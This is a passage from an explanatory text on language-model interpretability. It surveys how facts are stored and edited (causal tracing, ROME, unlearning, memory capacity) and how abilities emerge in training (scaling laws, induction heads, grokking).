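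Researchers who allow only linear maps could also miss curved features, such as the circle for the days of the week. If they allow curved maps, they need to limit how flexible the maps can be, because a flexible enough map can fit anything. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit.

People with practical aims can accept the conclusion, since they can use either of two explanations if both predict what the model will do and how to change it. But explanations that agree on every case so far may disagree on the next one, and safety researchers care most about untested cases. Step 5 is the least certain part of the argument. A large model has more candidate explanations, but its components also serve many tasks, and fewer explanations would fit all of them.

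### What would count as passing

Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five dimensions. The table's right-hand column applies each one to the account of the Dallas prompt.

| Dimension | What it measures | A demanding test for the Dallas account |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | the graph gives the size of each effect before anyone suppresses a feature |
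| Completeness | how much of the behaviour the parts account for | error terms contribute little to "Austin" |
| Stability | whether the finding survives new seeds, settings and wordings | a second transcoder, trained from another seed, gives the same route |
| Causal validity | whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | swapping the state changes the capital and leaves unrelated answers alone |
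| Human interpretability | whether the explanation helps people | people who have seen the graph predict Claude's answers to new prompts better than people who haven't |

Each dimension has its own measures. For paraphrases, they take the effect $s$ of the same intervention on several wordings of a prompt and compute

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If suppressing the Texas features lowers the score for "Austin" by 8, 7 and 9 on three wordings, the result is 0.99. If it lowers the score by 8, 0 and 1, the result is 0.42, and the researchers' explanation probably applies to only the first wording.

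The framework has no minimum score. Barez and colleagues admit that any threshold may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. Comparisons are easier to defend than fixed thresholds. An explanation should do clearly better on the trained model than on a random one, its components should matter more than an equal number of random components, and if it is meant to be useful, it should beat the best simple method. It should also yield predictions about kinds of input that the researchers set aside before they started.

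*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants get an olympiad-level mathematical problem and a model that has solved it. They must predict whether the model will also solve variants of the problem, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle, or whether its success was brittle. Each prediction has a clear right answer, which the organisers can check by generating the variants and testing the model on them.

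In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58 percent of the time and a method based on the model's internal confidence 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's margin of error was 7.5 points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing. An entrant could win with a classifier that explains nothing, so a winning method would still need a patching experiment to show that the activations it relies on are the ones that make the model's solution robust.

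## Where and how facts are stored

Factual recall is among the simplest model behaviours to study, because the answer is often a single word that anyone can check. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model answers "Paris". Training has stored that link somewhere in the model's parameters. A developer who knew where a fact was stored could correct it if it was outdated, or delete it if it was private, without retraining the model. Researchers know roughly which parts of a model take part in recall and roughly how much a model can store, but they disagree about whether a single fact has a location at all.

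### Neurons as keys and values

The formula for an MLP layer can be written as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i + b_2$$

Here $k_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$, $b_i$ is entry $i$ of $b_1$, and $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this sum as a memory. The layer compares the residual stream $h$ with each key $k_i$ and adds the matching value $v_i$ in proportion to how well they agree. One neuron's key might match text about the Eiffel Tower, for instance, and its value might raise the score for "Paris". (The keys and values of attention heads are something else.)

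"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether each neuron's key, the set of weights that determines how strongly it activates, matches recognizable patterns in text. The test used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 neurons, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that best matched the key. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word. In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television programmes.

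The values fit the idea less well. The researchers identified the token each value promotes most and checked whether it came next in the key's best-matching passage. It almost never did in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the share rose to only 3.5 percent, though that is thousands of times the chance rate. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the token the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. If such a layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location, it probably uses many neurons to do so.

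The key-value memory interpretation has held up fairly well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends it in a comparison with newer tools, consistent with the neuron studies by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. But a neuron that responds to the Eiffel Tower doesn't necessarily store any facts about it.

### From the subject to the answer

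As in the Danube prompt, attention heads have to bring information about the subject to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the parts work together in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the residual stream at its last token, "Tower". These might include Paris, France and iron.
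2. Attention heads carry the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract from the subject's representation the property that the relation asks for.

To test the first step, they decoded the residual stream at the subject's last token as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", this gave tokens such as "Marvel" and "Stark". In the upper layers of GPT-2, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the outputs of a block of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

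To study the other steps, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens in several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The remaining words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. In 68 percent of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention layer promoted the correct token above all others at the last position. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the attention heads were selecting it rather than passing on the top-ranked token.

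Attention layers may store some facts too, not just MLP layers. In about 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, an attention head's own matrices linked the subject with the answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) cites later work that also suggests attention layers can encode facts.

Both models are old, and decoding the residual stream this way is only approximate, especially in early layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found support for the early first step using a different method on newer models. They froze the subject's representation after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 facts per model, the subject on average needed no more processing after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1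 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the location of facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs. For the Eiffel Tower they would be:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that the probability of "Paris" drops.
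3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation $h$ from the first run.

The indirect effect of $h$ is the amount of probability that comes back:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Paris})$$

Across 1,000 facts tested in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall the fact as the model processes the end of the subject's name. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) found weaker but detectable traces of the same pattern with spoken prompts.

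They then tested the conclusion by changing a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the matrix $W_2$ of one MLP layer as the memory. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it replaces this matrix, here called $W$, with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

- $k_*$ is the key for the Eiffel Tower. In ROME, a key is the list of activations of all the layer's neurons, not the input weights of one neuron. The researchers average it over several texts that end in the subject's name.
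- $v_*$ is the new value. An optimiser searches for an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Rome" but changes its completions of "Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
- $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together, estimated from Wikipedia text.
- $\Lambda$ is the gap between the new value and the layer's current output for the Eiffel Tower, scaled so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly.

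For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$. The edit therefore barely affects subjects that activate quite different neurons, and $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of activity that most subjects have in common. In the example model, the edit can alter all 67 million entries of $W$, but the two vectors that define it contain only 20,480 numbers in total. The change is "rank one", meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify which layer someone has edited.

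Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time on the original prompt and 96.4 percent of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, close to the 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted every fact, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4 percent.

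Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as the tracing results had suggested. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a non-transformer model. According to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), locating a fact and then editing those parameters is still one of the main approaches.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

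Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If edits only worked well in the layers where tracing locates a fact, editing layer 6 should have worked badly for these facts.

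Editing other layers worked just as well as editing the layers that tracing had identified. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. But tracing also failed to predict success when they used other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried different kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was related to success for only one kind, in which they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using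 tracing to choose the layer.

An edit can succeed without changing the original fact. ROME adds a signal for "Rome" that outweighs the one for "Paris", and it can do this in any layer whose output still reaches the attention heads that extract the answer. So a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also reports accurate edits in many layers, including attention layers, although edits to MLP layers worked better overall.

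Hochman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an edit succeeds when it changes any step that recall depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. For each fact, they searched for a small set of layers that was enough to process the subject. In a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, the chosen layers processed her name, while the other layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough for that fact. The sets averaged about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and the layers were not always consecutive. For about 80 percent of facts, a second set also worked, usually a deeper and larger one.

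They infer from this that models store facts across many layers. The experiment supports only a weaker claim, because some necessary layers may only convert the subject into a form another layer can use. They also say it's unclear whether models use the second set of layers in normal operation. But their results make it hard to defend the view that one MLP layer holds the fact and the rest of the model merely reads it.

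### What an edit doesn't change

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists four usual requirements for an edit. The edit should change only the target fact, alter few parameters, hold across rephrasings and contexts, and leave the model's general quality intact. An edit can meet all four without changing what follows from the fact. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that it was in Italy, but an edited model might not.

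*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) measured such consequences when it compared its own method, FiNE, with ROME. These are its scores for Llama 2 13B, in percent:

| Test | Before editing | ROME | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact | 26.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| The new fact, under another name for the subject | 27.4 | 72.0 | 83.6 |
| Logical consequences | 25.5 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Questions that need a further reasoning step | 25.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 |

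Both methods inserted nearly every fact, but the edited models did no better than the original on the logical consequences of those facts. The results for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B were similar. FiNE was far better at leaving other facts unchanged, so more precise editing doesn't seem to improve performance on logical consequences.

Some edits do change what a model writes about related facts, though these changes don't follow logically from the edit. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a detail that would suit a famous physician.

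ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in ordinary training. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then couldn't answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

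If facts were stored in a key-value memory, training on a sentence that starts with Hawthorne would change what the model retrieves for his name but have little effect on what it retrieves for the title of the music. The model can still reverse the sentence when it appears in the prompt, because attention heads can then draw on both halves.

In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues found that models handled reversals much better with the statements in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Adding reversals and other inferences to the fine-tuning data improved the results. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same year, learned to fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word. Given a line of a poem, it was better than GPT-4o at producing the line before it. The reversal curse therefore depends heavily on the training method and the form of the data. Developers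 of left-to-right models can reduce it by stating facts in both directions in the training data, but this doesn't teach the model a general rule that each direction follows from the other.

### The lookup that nobody could take apart

Even if researchers knew which layers looked up a fact, they would still have to explain how those layers did it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, using the narrow task of naming the sport an athlete plays. "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common names, so the model has to combine them before it can answer "basketball".

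The outline matched the three-step account. The first layers gathered the parts of the name at its last token. After a few more MLP layers, a linear probe could read the sport from the residual stream, and attention heads later moved it to the end of the prompt. But the researchers couldn't break the work of those MLP layers into steps they understood. The lookup was spread over many neurons, and the same neurons helped with many athletes. The evidence didn't support one hypothesis they had considered, that individual neurons first recognise the athlete and then supply all the facts about him.

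DeepMind's researchers suspected that there might be no simpler mechanism to find. No rule links people's names to the sports they play, so the model has to memorise each pair, and the intermediate numbers need not mean anything as long as the result is right. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly distinguish a grasp of contingent facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, from a grasp of principles, for which a model replaces memorised cases with a compact circuit. If DeepMind's suspicion is right, researchers should expect to find a readable mechanism for principles but only a lookup table for contingent facts.

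Newer work does not contradict this explanation. Hochman and colleagues looked for a stage at which the model identifies the subject before retrieving anything about it. They tried to decode the subject's full name from each layer on the main path, and succeeded for only 13 percent of facts in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen. So far there is little evidence that a model first works out who someone is and then looks up the details, though their decoding method may miss some cases.

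### How much a model can hold

Researchers have measured the capacity of models better than the location of facts. The two best-known estimates both compare the information in a dataset with what a trained model still gets wrong:

$$\text{bits stored} = H(\text{data}) - \sum_t \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t}$$

$H$ is the amount of information in the data, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct item at step $t$. Suppose the data are a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, it still lacks 2 bits per token, so it has stored 9 million of the 11 million bits. Researchers enlarge the dataset until the stored amount stops growing, then divide that amount by the number of parameters.

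Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models can store by training them on invented biographies with attributes such as a birth date, university and employer. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Reducing the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 8 made no difference. With 1,000 appearances, even models without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention layers can therefore store facts in the absence of MLP layers, so MLP layers may be important in ordinary models because facts are easier to learn there during training.

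In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns that a model could learn instead of memorising. The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimates come to

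$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 16 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 2 \text{ GB}, \qquad 8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ GB}$$

At 16 bits per parameter, the model's file is 16 GB, so these are about an eighth and a little over a fifth of its size.

The estimates differ partly because the higher one counts everything a model can memorise, while the lower one counts only the facts in the biographies, even though the model also used parameters to learn the sentences around them. The model must also be able to retrieve a biographical fact from a person's name, whereas it only has to continue a random string from its beginning. Repetition matters too, because anything that appears only a few times in the training data will take up less of the capacity. Neither estimate measures the share of its capacity that an ordinary model uses for facts.

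An ordinary model's training data far exceed either limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version could memorise about one bit for every 520 training tokens, so it must rely on patterns for most of what it predicts. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on ordinary text memorised less of each passage once the data exceeded their capacity.

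*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references. In 16 models from four families, recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and how often the topic appeared in the training data. The curve explained about 60 percent of the variation in recall. Larger models mainly extended recall to rarer topics. In the weakest cases, models made up references that followed a template.

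If the example model were anywhere near its storage capacity, it would also have too few neurons to give most facts one of their own, even if each neuron had a clear main meaning. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 12.8 billion bits, or about 24,000 for each of its 524,288 neurons, enough for 1,500 birth dates per neuron.

### Separating what is memorised from what is general

Researchers can try to separate everything a model has memorised from the abilities it uses on all kinds of text, instead of looking for one fact at a time. Merullo and colleagues attempted this in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, which Goodfire published in November 2025. Curvature measures how quickly the model's loss rises when its parameters move a small distance in a given direction.

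Almost every text depends on the parameters for grammar, so changing them raises the loss on almost every text, and the average curvature of the loss is high. Changing the parameters that reproduce one memorised passage greatly raises the loss on that passage but barely affects other texts, so the curvature averaged over many texts is low.

To apply this to a weight matrix $W$, the researchers write it as a sum:

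$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \gamma_i \alpha_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the main directions in which the matrix's inputs vary, and $\alpha_j$ measures how much they vary along each one. The vectors $u_i$ and numbers $\gamma_i$ describe the gradients of the loss at the matrix's output in the same way. The researchers sort the terms by curvature and delete those with the lowest curvature, which they can do without a list of memorised passages.

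In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the edit removed about 97 percent of the ability to recite memorised passages. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a text in the prompt hardly changed. But the model got worse at recalling facts without such a text, and its arithmetic fell to about two thirds of its previous level. The drop in arithmetic suggests that the model partly relies on narrow, specialised parameters for sums, though it may not have memorised each one.

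The model could still name the capitals of countries almost as well as before, but its recall of company chief executives dropped by 78 percent. Dividing memorised from general knowledge would therefore put some facts on each side. Common facts may depend on parameters that the model also uses for many other things, which would make them harder to remove without affecting those other uses.

In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues assigned a set of neurons to each repeated passage during training, so that what the model memorised would collect in those neurons, which could then be switched off. Because the researchers choose in advance where memorised text will go, this method can't show where facts are stored in an existing model.

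### How to find out whether a fact has a place

A fact is stored in a particular place, in a useful sense, if someone can erase it by removing a small, identifiable part of the weights without harming similar facts. Edits like ROME don't show whether this is possible, because they can write a new answer without removing the old one. Deletion is a better test, but a fact can seem deleted when it is still in the weights. In 2024 Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts, which couldn't be guessed from the retrained ones. The unlearning methods had mostly blocked access to the facts and left them in the weights.

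A decisive experiment could start with a fully documented model such as OLMo. Researchers would add several thousand invented facts to the training data, in varied wordings, with some repeated ten times and others a thousand. They would then use tracing to predict where each fact is stored, and delete the part of the weights there that contributes most to that fact. For comparison, they would delete equally large parts of other layers, chosen in the same way. Then they would fine-tune the model on half of the deleted facts and test whether the other half came back.

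If facts stayed deleted only when the deletion was in the predicted place, they would have specific locations, and Hase and colleagues' result would mean only that editing other parts of the model can overwrite a fact. If deletions worked equally well in many layers, or if facts kept coming back until the deletions also damaged neighbouring facts, developers would have to stop looking for single facts and remove knowledge only in bulk. The answer might also depend on how often a fact appears in the training data, with rare facts stored in one place and common ones in several.

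## How knowledge and skills are acquired in training

Before training a large model, a developer can estimate fairly well how good it will be at predicting text. Estimating what else the model will be able to do is much harder, and nobody can reliably predict which features or circuits it will form, or when. Researchers have closely followed a few cases of learning, mostly in small networks.

### What scaling laws predict

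The quantity that developers forecast is the loss, which is the penalty $-\ln p$ averaged over many tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ like this:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The constant $N_c$ depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. Because this is a power law, each doubling of $N$ lowers the loss by the same proportion, here 5 percent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model could be much deeper and narrower than another with the same number of parameters and have nearly the same loss.

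Taken literally, the formula gives a loss of zero for an infinitely large model, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with three terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, the second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For the 6.4-billion-parameter example model trained on 128 billion tokens, the second term is 0.19 and the third is 0.32. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.04, which raises the typical probability of the correct token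 by about 4 percent. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.06.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computing should go into size. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with as much computing as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Developers who had followed Kaplan and colleagues had built models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

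The two groups disagreed partly because small models are sensitive to details of training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and other settings that a developer chooses before training. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations, they got an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters, though they checked its forecasts only up to 268 million. Longer extrapolations are riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula's errors grow as the gap in computing widens between the models used to fit it and the model being forecast.

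A power law in the loss also reveals little about what a model has learned. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small transformers trained on random walks through a random graph of 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though neither the graph nor the walks contained one.

### From the average to particular abilities

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests of ability from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as the loss decreased. On the others it fluctuated, jumped, showed no trend or got worse. The pattern could also change with the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell as the loss decreased in one study but rose steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

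The loss is still informative about a model's abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But a developer can't use this to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached yet. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes replacing scaling-law formulas with a trained network, still describes reliable forecasts of abilities as an open challenge.

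Some sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a test may give no credit unless every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right 80 percent of the time, it completes a ten-token answer correctly only 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, this rises to 35 percent, and at 95 percent to 60. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. This explains only some cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in measures that give partial credit.

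Sudden changes in single abilities are compatible with a smooth average. Michaud and colleagues showed how in 2023 with a simple model of learning. Suppose training teaches separate skills one at a time, the most useful first, and skill number $k$ matters for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

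$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in $n$, even though the network acquires each skill all at once. Real abilities may not come in such units.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

The best-known ability with a sudden start is completing a repeated pattern. If a text contains A B and later A again, a good guess for the next token is B. In the "Aunt Sally" example, this is how a model could predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt", even if it had never seen the name in training. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism that uses two attention heads in different layers:

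1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* at the position of B attends to the token just before it and writes information about A into the residual stream there.
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second A forms a query that matches any position preceded by A. That position is B's.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the second A, which raises the output score for B.

The induction head can only find B because the previous-token head has already marked it, so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers.

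To see when models acquire in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much a model gains from a longer context. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the same period in which induction heads formed. The overall loss curve had only a small bump at that point.

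The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers changed the architecture to let each key include part of the key from the previous position, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models made the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model can't provide this kind of evidence, because it only shows what the model relies on at that moment.

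Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but their causal evidence was strongest for small models without MLP layers. Later work suggests that induction heads are only part of how large models learn from examples in a prompt. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt found that heads that represent the task as a whole contribute most to learning from a few examples, and that some of these heads start as induction heads earlier in training.

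In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar repetition task in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They took a model's last saved copy that couldn't do the task and gave 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns from the next copy, which could. This recovered most of the improvement, so the older copy had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. For most of training, though, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so a change that looks abrupt may still have included a good deal of gradual improvement.

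### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The most complete account of learning comes from a tiny network trained on an artificial task. Power and colleagues (2022) noticed that networks trained on simple arithmetic could get all their training examples right early on, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero at 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

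The trained network places each number on circles, like the circle for the days of the week. For a circle with frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the computation has three steps:

1. The token vectors for $a$ and $b$ supply $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply and combine these to get the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

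$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrix combines the result with $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

If $c$ is the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113. The angle is then zero or a whole number of full turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum. Since 113 is prime, every other $c$ gives less than 1. With a single circle the margin can be tiny. For $k = 1$, an answer off by one still gets 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding the cosines from several circles. In the main example, $k$ was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

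Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They removed everything except these frequencies from each copy's outputs and measured the loss again. This restricted loss fell while performance on new pairs was still poor, so the network was building the general method long before its test score improved. Removing only these frequencies damaged the network's answers on its training pairs, and the damage grew over training as the network gradually switched from memory to calculation.

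The network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes through the data and built up the circles until about pass 9,400. It then lost its memorised answers over about the next 4,600 passes, and the test score jumped only then. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the circles because they give correct answers with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Beckmann and Queloz cite a related finding that a network's complexity rises while it memorises and falls just as it begins to generalise.

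Some of the mechanism also exists in ordinary language models. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and use the helix to add. However, Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pre-training. Pre-training data is far more varied, and a model sees most of it only a few times instead of thousands. The method is also hard to use as an early warning, because the researchers needed the finished circuit to know what to measure while it was forming.

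### How facts build up and fade

Unlike addition, facts about particular people follow no general rule. In 2024 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues added passages of invented facts to the pre-training data of OLMo models and tracked the probability the models gave to the right answers. Each exposure immediately raised this probability, but the gain faded as the model trained on other text. The model learned a fact when new exposures came before the earlier gains had disappeared.

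Suppose each exposure to a fact adds one unit and half of any gain is lost every 10,000 steps, which simplifies the measured fading, which was closer to a power law. A fact that appears every 1,000 steps then builds up to about 15 units, while one that appears every 100,000 steps never gets much beyond one, however long training lasts. This helps explain why models recall rare topics poorly. Chang and colleagues also found that models forgot facts faster when the text was repeated verbatim than when it was paraphrased, and that larger models gained more from each exposure.

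Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birth month is. If all 12 months are equally common, a model at this stage gives each a probability of one twelfth, so its loss on the month is 2.48. The loss stayed at about this level for a long time before the models began to learn when each person was born.

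During this plateau, the models were forming the attention circuits that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model produces the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model attention patterns from a model that was already past the plateau, the new model's plateau was shorter. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, and longer when there were more people to learn about. Once the models could recall facts, they also started giving confident answers about people they had never encountered. Fine-tuning them on new people quickly damaged their recall of the old ones.

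These experiments studied exposure and recall under controlled conditions. It isn't clear how long such plateaus last in an ordinary model, which learns millions of facts at the same time, some appearing far more often than others.

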